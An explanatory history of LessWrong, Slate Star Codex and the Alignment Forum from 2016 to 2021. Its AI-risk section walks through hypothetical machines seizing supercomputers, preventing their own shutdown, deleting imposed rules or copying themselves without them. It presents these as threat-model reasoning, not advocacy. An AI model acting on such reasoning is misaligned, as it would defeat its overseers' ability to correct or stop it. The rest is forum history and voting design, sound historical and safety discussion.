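# Rationalist online communities and AI risk ideas, 2016–2021

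## What was the rationalist community, and what did it believe about AI by 2016?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who gathered around the website LessWrong and a few related blogs to study and practise better reasoning. It is unrelated to rationalism in the history of philosophy. Its members wrote about probability, psychology, economics and how to run one's own life. Many also came to think that AI might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans, a possibility they called AI risk. Between 2016 and 2021, when most of the public gave it little thought, they argued about it on LessWrong, on the blog Slate Star Codex and, from 2018, on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on alignment, which is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

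### From Overcoming Bias to Slate Star Codex

The community's concern with AI predates its blogs. In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to hasten the arrival of advanced AI. He then began to worry about what such systems would do, and the institute turned to research on keeping them safe. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list on the subject. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, his correspondents' reasoning exasperated him, his attempts to teach people Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) failed, and he withdrew to do research. When the research went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach people to reason first, then find AI safety researchers among them.

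He got a place to do it in November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about why people believe false things and how they might stop. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists its early contributors, among them the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the best-known book on AI risk. Yudkowsky posted daily for long stretches, and readers call his essays of 2006–2009 the Sequences. In them he treats a probability as a measure of how sure a person is, so it makes sense to put 10 per cent on a nuclear war this century even though the century will happen only once. He also drew on psychologists' research into biases in human judgement, some of which later failed to replicate. The habit of putting numbers on unrepeatable events lasted better, and it matters for AI risk because someone who thinks this way can take a 10 per cent chance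 of human extinction very seriously while expecting humanity to survive.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky used the essays to start LessWrong, a community blog where readers could post and vote, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong drew more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. From 2010 to 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long piece of fan fiction, and a quarter of the 1,636 LessWrong readers surveyed in 2013 had found the site through it. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* records that four of MIRI's larger donors that year had also first come across the institute through the story.

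Much of the teaching then moved offline, to workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded in 2011. In February 2013 one of LessWrong's most popular writers, a psychiatrist with the pen name Scott Alexander, started the blog Slate Star Codex, where he wrote about medicine, politics and statistics as well as AI. Other prominent writers left for their own blogs at about that time, and MIRI had enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research. LessWrong went into a steady decline, which *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) dates to 2015–2016.

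Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, overlapped heavily with the rationalist community. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 664 of 3,060 respondents, about 22 per cent, called themselves effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years in July 2016 and MIRI $500,000 that August. It funded MIRI although its staff wrote in their note on the grant that they had "strong reservations about the technical research" they had reviewed.

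### The argument in 2016

By 2016 the case for worrying about AI had settled into a fairly standard form. MIRI had stated it briefly in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) and *Four Background Claims* (2015). In September, Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explained it in plain language, loosely following Bostrom's book.

All of them assume that machines will eventually reach human intelligence and go well past it. MIRI thought this would probably happen within a century, barring catastrophe, but declined to be more exact. Hanson had argued for versions of the opposite view, that there is no general intelligence, only a collection of special-purpose skills, so computers will only get better at one narrow task after another. MIRI answered that people readily master fields that were completely foreign to their ancestors, which is hard to explain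 if the mind is made up of separate modules.

Alexander gives the example of a very intelligent machine with one apparently harmless goal, to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year.

Greater intelligence would not by itself replace that goal with a nobler one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is as useful for calculating pi as for medicine. Many people doubt the thesis because humans have grown more peaceful as they have grown more knowledgeable, and they expect a mind far above ours to see what is right and act on it. Bostrom replied that even if moral facts exist and move any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever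 faculty takes such facts in. Alexander's comparison is with people who use contraception even though they know why evolution gave them a sex drive.

The thesis is weaker than it sounds, though. LessWrong's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes clear that it concerns which designs are possible, not how likely engineers are to build them. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended a narrower version, that people who can build human-level AI can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. This removes one reason not to worry about AI, but the case for worrying depends on the rest of the argument.

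Most of the alarm comes from the claim that a machine would seize computers and keep people from turning it off as a means to its goal, without any hatred or fear of death. On its own hardware, the machine can produce a trillion digits in the year. TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, is 200 times faster, so a plan that spends one month seizing it and eleven months using it would produce about 183 trillion. If a failed attempt wastes only the month, the plan produces more digits on average whenever its chance of success is better than about 1 in 2,200. If people respond to a failed attempt by switching the machine off, the chance has to be better than about 1 in 180, which is still low. Taking over every computer in the world would produce even more digits. And because a machine that is off calculates nothing, plans that keep people from turning it off also produce more.

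The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the same case about a chess-playing robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), and Bostrom named it instrumental convergence. The argument is that survival, resources and an unchanged goal are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to seek them. This argument provoked a good deal of anger. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls members of his audiences standing up, red in the face, to object.

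*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, makes a calmer objection. The objection is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of moves that its makers gave it to search. Seizing a supercomputer is not one of those moves, so it is neither good nor bad for the program. This seems right about the chess and Go programs of the time, but it has much less force against a system that makes plans about the physical world, a case the post also raises. Much therefore depends on whether anyone would build such a system and give it an open-ended goal. A goal with an end point, such as computing the first hundred digits of pi, gives a system far less reason to seize resources.

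The danger depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Rationalists use the word "takeoff" for AI's progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In one of Alexander's hypothetical timelines, machines match the average human in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, which gives people 50 years to test and correct them. A fast takeoff lasts only days or weeks, and a machine with the wrong goal might be impossible to correct by the time anyone noticed the mistake.

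A machine that improves itself might drive a fast takeoff. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes one that starts the year making advances in AI at a rate of forty a year, each of which speeds it up by 10 per cent. By the end of March it makes one every second. The gaps between advances shrink by a constant fraction, as in a geometric series, so any number of advances fit into a few months. This result depends on the steady 10 per cent speedup. If each advance is also 10 per cent harder to find than the one before, the gap stays at nine days and progress does not accelerate. Alexander did not claim to know which would happen, and called the feedback loop one more possibility to worry about.

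The community had never agreed on this point. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected progress to come in many pieces from many firms and to spread among them, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, likewise expected a "soft takeoff" in which many sectors of society adjust together, though he did not rule out a hard takeoff. MIRI described the claim that an AI system could gain a decisive advantage over humanity as the most uncertain of those it listed, but still clearly endorsed it.

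Adding rules may not make the machine safe. If its programmers forbid it to take other people's computers, its best plan may be to delete that rule. If they forbid that too, its best plan may be to build a copy of itself without either rule. Alexander follows a similar chain for a machine told to cure cancer, and each patch leaves another gap. On MIRI's account, human values are too complex for a short list, and a list that is nearly right may be nearly useless, just as a phone number with one wrong digit does not reach the intended person.

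One objection is that a machine this intelligent would know what its makers had meant. MIRI agreed, but argued that knowing this would not make the machine care, and that programmers would have to build the caring in beforehand, which nobody knew how to do. A stronger version of the objection is that a system might learn from people what they want, and its makers might then direct it to act on what it had learned. Alexander answered "Maybe" to a proposal along these lines. He worried about hidden flaws, about how to code it, and about what would happen if it worked, since a machine that faithfully obeyed the head of one company would give that person enormous power. MIRI's statement that computers do exactly what their programmers told them applies better to a hand-written goal than to a neural network trained on examples, and forum writers later reworked this part of the argument.

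These steps rested on thought experiments and analogies with evolution and economics, not on experimental evidence. A reader could accept the logic about pi and still doubt that engineers would ever build the machine it describes. MIRI nevertheless concluded that somebody should start basic research early because it takes a long time.

### Why public attention fell

For about a year this argument had a large audience. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) gives the sequence of events. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published a joint warning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July and became a bestseller. In October Elon Musk guessed that AI was humanity's biggest existential threat. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such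 dangers, published an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and many AI experts signed it.

The researchers reporters most wanted to hear from did not join in. *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir by an AI researcher who was then new to the field, describes how Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning, all played down the danger just as their methods were starting to work. Bengio soon conceded that it might be useful for a few people to think about it. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell had co-written the field's main textbook, but younger colleagues dismissed him as belonging to an older school, from before the field turned to machine learning.

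Journalists also tired of the story. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) mocked reporters for repeatedly quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher, under shrill headlines, and remarked that fear-mongering "always loses its edge over time". Reporters also had other complaints about AI, though studies disagree on how critical the news became. Of those reviewed in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Nguyen and Hekman (2022) found that the tone of four outlets grew more critical over time, while Garvey and Maskal (2020) found that coverage between 1956 and 2018 was mostly positive. Nguyen (2023) found that leading English-language outlets raised concerns about privacy, biased data, security and disinformation, among others. Some researchers began to call talk of extinction a distraction from problems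 like these.

The evidence for the fall in attention is mostly recollection, and counts of news stories do not clearly show it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined thirty years of *New York Times* coverage and found two to three times as much optimism as pessimism, but also a fear of losing control of AI that had grown in recent years. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds that AI risk, broadly defined, took up little of the *Wall Street Journal* before 2016 but was a persistent subject afterward. The burst of celebrity warnings about extinction probably faded while coverage of AI's other dangers continued. Extinction warnings did not return on that scale until 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement on the subject, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real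 and what should we do about them?*

Around 2016, few people were still working on AI risk, and most of them knew of one another. MIRI, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge continued their research. A small group within machine learning published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, and a leading conference in the field held its first workshop on AI safety. People outside these groups were polite about the subject. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher recalls telling strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. The rationalist blogs were still a place for long public argument, but LessWrong was by then close to its lowest level of activity.

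## Why did LessWrong decline, and how was it rebuilt?

Readers left LessWrong more slowly than writers did. Google Analytics counted 52.2 million page views between the site's opening in February 2009 and 3 January 2017, an average of about 18,000 a day. Traffic began to fall in early 2012 and declined for almost five years. Throughout that decline, the site still had at least five times the traffic of the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for that movement.

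Posting and commenting held up longer than readership. In *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), Ruby Bloom, who analysed the site's records for the team that rebuilt it, found that most measures of activity peaked around 2011 and then stayed level or fell slightly until 2015. Bloom calls the next period the "Great Decline of 2015-2017". Far fewer people posted or commented, and shortly before the relaunch newcomers had stopped commenting altogether. The early, slow loss of readers may therefore have had different causes from the later collapse.

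### Explanations for the decline

Scott Alexander, who had left to write Slate Star Codex, gave eight reasons for the decline in a Reddit comment in August 2017. Five of them were about Yudkowsky and the people he attracted. Alexander thought Yudkowsky could write about decision theory, metaphysics and self-help as parts of one philosophy, but when other people wrote about the same subjects the site read like a random bulletin board. Yudkowsky could also present a strange idea without sounding like a crank, which few of his imitators managed. His subjects attracted real cranks, so good writers became embarrassed to appear beside them. Some members turned into parodies of the community. Alexander also described the readership as an awkward mixture of engineers with doctorates and lonely teenagers.

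Alexander also blamed how the site worked. Its rule against discussing politics was vague and poorly enforced. It also had two sections, Main for important posts and Discussion for everything else. Most people were too nervous to post in Main, so good work went into Discussion, while a few newcomers who didn't know better posted in Main, where everyone saw their work. Eventually the site got a bad reputation among rationalists. Experienced writers left for their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook, which left mostly newcomers on LessWrong and made its reputation worse. Alexander expected attempts to revive the site to fail because they addressed this cycle but ignored most of what had caused it.

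He also mentioned a user with far-right politics who abused the voting system. Readers could vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score for a post or its author is called karma. This user ran several accounts, which let him vote down people he disagreed with and vote himself back up. The moderators' tools were too crude to stop him. One regular wrote that knowing a single person could dominate a discussion this way made him less willing to post, so the abuse probably did harm beyond the votes themselves. It is less clear why it would drive away people who only came to read.

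The loss of the best-known writers is a more obvious cause. A short history on the EA Forum links the departures of Yudkowsky and Alexander around 2013 to a fall in the quality and number of posts. One critic blamed the site's rules. Writers had to publish on LessWrong to have their work discussed there, which put off Robin Hanson from the start, and the rule against politics was one of Alexander's reasons for leaving. Another reader answered that the comments on Slate Star Codex showed why LessWrong should avoid politics. Page views had been falling for about a year before Alexander left. The departures probably sped up a decline that had already begun, and some were a result of it.

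Ordinary users had their own explanations. Some missed the people who had argued for fun, and thought that long, combative debate was going out of fashion across the internet. Others complained about newcomers who wanted to debate philosophy without having read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays. Regulars often told these newcomers to read them. This saved time when the essays answered the question, but one user complained that they often didn't, and that the habit made LessWrong look like a cult.

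Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuilding, thought LessWrong had declined for a more basic reason. Any online forum will decay unless somebody works to prevent it, and nobody at LessWrong had the motivation, the authority and the money to do so. Its software was a modified copy of Reddit's from about 2008. By his account, adding a simple link-sharing feature would have taken three weeks of getting permissions and hiring a contractor who first had to make sense of the code. Almost every volunteer who tried to work on it gave up. People also kept waiting for someone else to solve the problem. Habryka himself lost months hoping that Arbital, another site with rationalist backing, would replace LessWrong.

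Habryka's account is compatible with most of Alexander's. An owner with time and authority could have fixed the weak moderation and the failure of Main. But Habryka's account explains less well why the site had done so well up to 2011 on the same software. Alexander's emphasis on Yudkowsky seems more convincing on this point, because Yudkowsky's writing gave people a reason to put up with the site's faults.

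### The case for a single conversation

The revival began with a post in late November 2016 by Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the workshop nonprofit CFAR. *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus* (2016) starts from the claim that the world is in serious danger and needs "something like a miracle of good thought" to survive. Salamon believed that rationalists and effective altruists had a real chance of helping, partly because of what they had already achieved. But she thought they would have to build on each other's thinking about the technical problems of AI safety, the wider world in which those problems arise, and how to reason.

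For this she wanted a single conversation, in which people reply to one another, share a vocabulary, and build on arguments that the group has already accepted as probably right. When someone points out an error, others answer the point or change their view. It also helps if everybody has read the same core posts. She wrote that LessWrong had once worked like this, but that by 2016 you could not assume that five rationalists you met had all read any particular thing. A good post might get no reply, and its critics might go on writing as though it did not exist.

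Salamon's argument explains why people worried about AI would care about forum software. Most of the field's ideas were still informal, so two people could easily spend months on the same argument without knowing it. But they may not all have needed to publish in one place. A commenter argued that strong writers like their independence and that LessWrong should mostly collect links to work on other sites, as the technology site Hacker News does. That would have given people a common place to argue while letting them keep their own blogs.

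The same commenter complained that nobody could tell who owned LessWrong, because its banner carried three different logos. Salamon proposed putting one person in charge as "BDFL", or benevolent dictator for life, a half-joking title programmers use for the leader of an open-source project. She suggested Matthew Graves, a moderator who posted as Vaniver, and offered to take the idea to Yudkowsky, to MIRI and to Trike Apps, the company that ran the site. Most of those who replied agreed, although some wanted to consider other candidates first, and one pointed out that appointing a dictator doesn't guarantee a benevolent one. Traffic rose over the next few weeks, but by much less than it had fallen since 2012.

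### The relaunch

Graves had been trying to organise a new LessWrong since 2015. In *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017), he admits that he lacked some of the necessary skills and never had time to make it his top priority. Habryka joined him in 2017 and did most of the work. Ben Pace soon joined Habryka full-time and Raymond Arnold worked part-time, so for the first time the site had staff whose job was to run it. The budget was small. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave $80,000, and Eric Rogstad, who had helped to plan the software, gave $10,000. The project was legally part of CFAR, which kept its accounts and allowed donors to claim tax relief.

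They opened a public test version on 20 September 2017 at a temporary address, with all the old posts and comments copied over. In late October they began publishing Yudkowsky's new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, chapter by chapter. They had asked him for it to attract people to the site.

The team had promised users a vote on whether to move the new site to the main address. Only people who had more than 1,000 karma in September 2017 could vote. The move would not happen if over half of the votes were against it (*Leaving beta*, 2018). Of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to move and 15 voted to turn LessWrong into an archive (*LW Migration Announcement*, 2018). Turnout was 31 per cent, with 87 per cent of votes in favour of the move. The new site took over the main address on 22 March 2018.

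The vote result is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it looks, because nobody could vote to keep the old site running. One user wrote that he chose the move because archiving would stop people from editing their old posts. Another would have preferred to move after the team had fixed the comment editor, which broke any pasted link that contained an underscore. People also found the new site slow and hard to use on a phone. In the comments on *Leaving beta*, some people thanked the team for reviving LessWrong, including some who also complained about the software.

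Organisers of local meetings had a more serious worry, that the new site could cut off a route by which readers joined the community. LessWrong was the main source of newcomers to the San Francisco group, and the old site had listed upcoming meetings beside every post, where people came across them by accident. The developers disliked sidebars because they wanted each page to hold the reader's attention on one thing, but they agreed that meetings mattered and looked for somewhere else to list them.

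### How the new site worked

Habryka compared the rationalist community to a field of physics with no journals and only a ten-year-old textbook. People had good discussions on Facebook, but a week later nobody could find them, so nobody could build on them. He wanted posts that were good enough to become part of what everyone in the community was expected to know, and he wanted good criticism to be able to change that shared knowledge.

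The new front page therefore featured a small set of core works, at first Yudkowsky's collected essays, a selection of Alexander's and the Harry Potter story. Any user could also arrange posts, including other people's, into an ordered series called a sequence, which readers could vote and comment on as a whole. The site tracked how much of each sequence a person had read. Sequences later suited AI research well, because researchers could split an argument too long for one post into parts and still give readers a single starting point.

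The design also had to let newcomers write badly without making everyone else read the results. Habryka did not think bad writing could or should disappear, since people learn by having bad ideas and hearing why they are bad. He compared newcomers to undergraduates, who say naive things about their subject for years before they can contribute to it. From interviews with leading commenters, he estimated that a new member needed three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting.

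Under his plan, a post would first appear on its author's personal page, which worked like a blog, and be shown to the author's subscribers. A moderator or a user with enough karma could then promote it to the front page, where a formula ranked posts by score and age so that popular posts rose and old ones sank. Moderators would also pick about three posts a week for a featured list, later called curated posts, for readers who didn't have time to look through everything. People could receive these posts by email.

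Personal pages were also meant to win back writers who had left. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017) describes a system that automatically copied posts from a writer's own blog, so that people could discuss them on LessWrong without the writer having to move there. The team also planned to let trusted authors moderate the comments on their own posts. This would give authors some of the independence they had on their blogs and let readers see which style of moderation produced the best discussion.

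To moderate the whole site, the team planned to give a large group of trusted users, the "Sunshine Regiment", limited powers such as hiding a comment or suspending a heated thread. This would spread out work that had exhausted earlier moderators. The staff got better tools against fake accounts, which let them see who had voted for a post, check the internet address behind an account and cancel all of a user's votes. They continued to discourage politics, and told authors that a post written mainly to rally people to action, rather than to explain something, probably belonged elsewhere.

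One critic thought the team was building the site for the wrong people. He argued that if LessWrong aimed to reduce threats to humanity, it should appeal to synthetic biologists, psychologists and national security officials, and the team should interview some of them before settling the design. He thought in-jokes and Harry Potter on the front page would put them off. Habryka replied that online communities more often fail by being boring than by being weird, and that some of LessWrong's oddities came from serious thought about how to argue. The Harry Potter story was also still bringing in many new readers. Habryka's approach was reasonable for a site that first had to survive, but it left the readership much as it was, weighted toward programmers and mathematicians.

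### How much should a vote count?

On most forums every vote counts the same. Habryka wanted people with a record of good contributions to have more influence, so he announced that the weight of a vote would be the logarithm, to base 5, of the voter's karma:

weight = log₅(karma)

A vote's weight is the base-5 logarithm of the user's karma, so each additional point of weight requires five times as much karma. A user with 25 karma (5²) has a vote worth 2, and a user with 3,125 karma (5⁵) has a vote worth 5, which is only two and a half times as much influence for 125 times as much karma.

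A user criticises the "new powers-of-five system" in *Dynamic Karma and Static Karma*, so some version of this rule did go into use. In 2018 the team decided that it made too little distinction between users, and replaced it with two kinds of vote. A click gives a normal vote, and holding the button down gives a strong one, meant for when the voter thinks it really matters. The developers picked the new vote weights by feel, and later adjusted them. The site's guide to voting, by the developer jimrandomh and others, gives the later weights, which compare with the announced ones as follows.

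| Voter's karma | Weight announced in 2017 | Later normal vote | Later strong vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 125 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 625 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3,125 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 15,625 | 6 | 2 | 9 |

Under the later system, a normal vote never counts for more than 2, so everyday voting is more equal than under the one Habryka announced. A strong vote, which users cast by holding the button down, can count for as much as 16 for someone with 500,000 karma. The leading users' power therefore depends on how often they cast strong votes, and the team relied mainly on good faith and the slight inconvenience of holding the button to keep them from doing it all the time.

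Habryka was also experimenting with a more ambitious scheme based on PageRank, the method Google had used to rank web pages. In this scheme, a person is trusted if trusted people vote for them. The definition is circular, but it can be written as a set of linear equations, one for each user, which a computer can solve to find how much each user is trusted.

Ilya Shpitser, a computer scientist who often commented on the site, said this would fail because groups can cheat by voting for one another. Website owners had done much the same to PageRank once a high ranking was worth money, and Google had to keep changing its method and hire people to look for cheats. Others replied that LessWrong could change its method too. It had far less money than Google, but its attackers were fewer and had much less to gain. Habryka added that the old site had had only one serious case of vote abuse, which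 he blamed on the lack of moderators' tools, and that the staff would investigate any suspicious voting they saw.

The reply is good, but it depends more on the moderators than on the formula. The logarithm makes cheating with several accounts easier. One account with 3,125 karma has a vote worth 5. The same karma split evenly among 25 accounts gives each one 125 karma and a vote worth 3, for a total of 75. Unless somebody is looking for fake accounts, a cheat gains by using many small ones.

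Shpitser's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that karma measures what a community already thinks, not whether a post is good. On a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, a high score shows that they agree with a post. Kaj Sotala, a longtime member, answered that anyone who finds a forum worth reading must think its users have fairly good judgement, so their votes are useful evidence of what else to read there. Both can be right. Votes can help a reader find a clear and original post about AI risk, but where most voters already take the risk seriously, a high score is weak evidence that the post's conclusion is true.

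Weighted votes could make this worse, because people whose posts the community likes gain more influence over later votes. *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, a later attack on the system, claims that it teaches readers that the big names are always right, even if every reader privately knows better. One of its milder suggestions is to keep displaying weighted scores but sort comments by the plain number of votes. One of the site's developers has defended the system as perhaps the most useful thing he worked on there, because on most of the internet a popular post attracts many newcomers, whose votes outnumber everyone else's.

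### What recovered and what did not

By May 2019 the number of people posting each month had recovered to about 75 per cent of earlier levels, according to Bloom's comparison of the new site with the old. The median post was about 1,000 words, up from 500, and post lengths closely matched those in the old Main section, where people had once been too nervous to post. More newcomers were reading and voting each month than at any time in the site's history. Some of them were probably old members with new accounts, but the recovery was not due only to old members returning.

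Comments had not recovered. Bloom suspected that people had once used LessWrong partly for casual conversation, as they now used Facebook, and that the new site met a different need. The median user now visited on two or three days a month, down from four or five until 2014. About 30 per cent of new users came back in their first month, as before, but only about 5 per cent were still returning after three months, compared with 20 per cent on the old site. Bloom had little confidence in these retention figures, which came from a quick first look. Still, new users were arriving about as fast as others left, and the site had hardly grown since its launch.

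A reader of *Data Analysis of LW* took this as a bad sign, reasoning that a site that was really valuable to its users would grow without effort. Bloom partly agreed, but pointed out that the old LessWrong had stayed useful for years after it stopped growing in 2011. The team also wanted progress on important problems rather than growth for its own sake, though Bloom admitted that it had not yet found a reliable way to produce much of that progress.

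Alexander had expected a revival to fail, and he was mostly wrong about posting. Full-time staff and new software brought many writers back, which supports Habryka's view that neglect had caused much of the decline. Yudkowsky's book weakens this evidence, because it appeared just as the numbers began to rise, and nobody can tell how many people came for the book and stayed. The shortage of comments better fits the view of users who thought that the people who enjoyed arguing had left.

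It also matters for Salamon's plan, because she had wanted replies and corrections as much as essays, and the site still lacked them. In 2018 one veteran remembered having to write his own software to keep up with hundreds of comments a day. He found it strange that posts on AI alignment now drew fewer comments than posts on decision theory once had, although far more people must have been working on AI by then. The new LessWrong was a better place to publish a long argument about AI than the old one had been in 2016, but an author could be less sure of getting an argument in reply.

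### The annual review, Lightcone and AI's share of the site

At the end of 2019 the team started an annual review as another way to get people to respond to important posts. Users look back at posts from the previous calendar year, after the first excitement has passed, and judge which have lasted. The team decided against using ordinary karma for this because it doesn't let people express how much better one post is than another. An early plan was for users with at least 1,000 karma to score each post from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that they would be happy to see it in a collection. In 2020 the team published its selection of 2018 posts as *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, a set of five small books, one of them about alignment. A second set, *The Engines of Cognition*, followed in 2021. The review gave posts a second chance to be criticized, and the books were the closest the site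 came to the updated textbooks Habryka had wanted.

By then the team was doing more than running LessWrong. It had helped to build the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement* explains that the Centre had adopted LessWrong's software for the latter. The team had also written software for a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that helped to distribute more than $30 million. It had opened an office in the San Francisco Bay Area for organisations concerned with humanity's long-term future, and held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it thought might make human extinction less likely.

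On 1 October 2021 the organisation that ran LessWrong became Lightcone Infrastructure, partly because sharing a name with the website had become confusing. Habryka's colleagues once laughed when he told a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out what the LessWrong team should make its top priority for LessWrong. A light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from here could ever reach, and Habryka took it as a symbol of how much a surviving humanity might one day fill with life. In *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), he writes that four years earlier he had seen the failing website as a key obstacle to the community's growth, but that running it well no longer seemed enough. Bloom took charge of the site.

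LessWrong's staff and funders were by this time deeply concerned with AI risk, but most posts on the site were about other things. The site sorts posts under six main topics: rationality, AI, understanding the world, improving it, practical advice and the community itself. According to *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), no topic accounted for more than 30 per cent of posts in 2021. The figure doesn't account for readership or votes, and many of the people writing about how to reason had come to the subject because of AI. Still, a visitor to the front page between 2018 and 2021 would usually have found AI risk among essays on many other subjects.

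That changed in April 2022, when posts about AI rose sharply while most other topics held steady. The front page was often almost entirely about AI. Yudkowsky had just published a despairing post about humanity's chances, and an even bleaker one followed in June. Google and OpenAI had released striking new models, and new training programmes were producing full-time safety researchers who wanted somewhere to write. Some people who worked on alignment told the site's developers that they found the change uncomfortable. The developers feared that people with other things to contribute would see a page full of AI and leave, and they began to steer new readers back towards the older essays on how to think.

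## What was the Alignment Forum for, and how did it work?

The Alignment Forum was a website where the 50 to 100 people most involved in alignment research could talk to one another in public. The LessWrong team opened it in October 2018. It replaced a smaller site that MIRI had started four years earlier and, like that site, let anyone read but only a few people write.

### The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

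LessWrong was an awkward place to discuss mathematics. According to *New forum for MIRI research* (2015), academics whom MIRI sent there to read about decision theory wondered why people there also discussed polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Some researchers instead talked in a closed email group, which newcomers could not easily find.

In late 2014, MIRI set up a site for these people. Anyone could read it, but only people MIRI invited could post. In *Welcome!* (2014), MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein hoped the site would get results out faster. MIRI had several results that were easy to write down but hard to explain to people unfamiliar with its work, and regular readers would already know why they mattered.

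On 18 March 2015, MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* announced the site's public launch, which allowed outsiders to contribute. The organisers had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians. An outsider could submit only a link to work published elsewhere. Members saw the link first, and it became public once two of them had liked it. People who submitted good work of their own could get permission to post directly.

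The subject matter was narrow. *Welcome, new contributors!* (LaVictoire, 2015) listed problems such as how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved, and how to design a machine that lets its makers correct it. General advances in machine learning were off-topic unless they bore directly on one of these problems.

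One LessWrong reader was appalled that a forum about safe AI would not discuss AI. The reader argued that making existing systems respect people's values, such as recommendation systems that show whisky advertisements to alcoholics, would do some good immediately. It would also teach researchers something about the harder problem, because engineering theory usually develops alongside working machines. A MIRI researcher replied that it should be easier to design a safe AI with unlimited computing power first and scale it down later, much as Turing worked out the basics of computer science before general-purpose computers existed. The reader pointed out that Babbage had designed such a computer nearly a century before Turing. Neither persuaded the other, but in 2018 the people who replaced the site conceded that its scope was too narrow.

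### Why they chose a forum

By then the old site was also hard to maintain and hard for newcomers to take part in. Its research programme was one of several approaches to alignment, and researchers who took different approaches needed to talk to each other. On 10 July, *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (Arnold, 2018) introduced a test version of a replacement, built on LessWrong's software. The software did not yet handle mathematics well. One researcher wrote that it "made me doubt my sanity" when editing one copy of an equation silently changed the other.

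The full site opened on 29 October with three introductory sequences, each on a different approach to alignment. Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) that it also took over everything on MIRI's old forum.

The founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have started a journal or a conference. On a forum, researchers could publish a post immediately and get replies the same day, and the founders expected comments and votes to serve as a faster form of peer review. Researchers could already publish on LessWrong and the OpenAI and DeepMind blogs, but none of these was set up for discussion across the whole field. Anna Salamon had made a similar argument for a single conversation among a much larger group.

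Some of the work would also have been hard to publish in a journal. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, complained a few weeks later that no venue in AI would take a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before. He said in *2018 Update* (2018) that the papers he had written for academic publication poorly explained what he had been confused about.

### Following a comment through the system

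Only members could post or comment directly on the Alignment Forum. They came mainly from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The software automatically copied, or "crossposted", everything they wrote there to LessWrong, where any user could reply.

Suppose a student spots a mistake in a proof in an Alignment Forum post. She can't comment there, so she points out the mistake in a comment on the LessWrong copy. Other LessWrong users can immediately see her comment, vote on it and reply, but it doesn't appear on the Alignment Forum until a member promotes it. A member who finds the comment useful can promote it directly, and replying to it from the Alignment Forum promotes it automatically. The student can then vote on the forum and earn karma there, although she still can't post. If members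 keep promoting and upvoting what she writes, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member.

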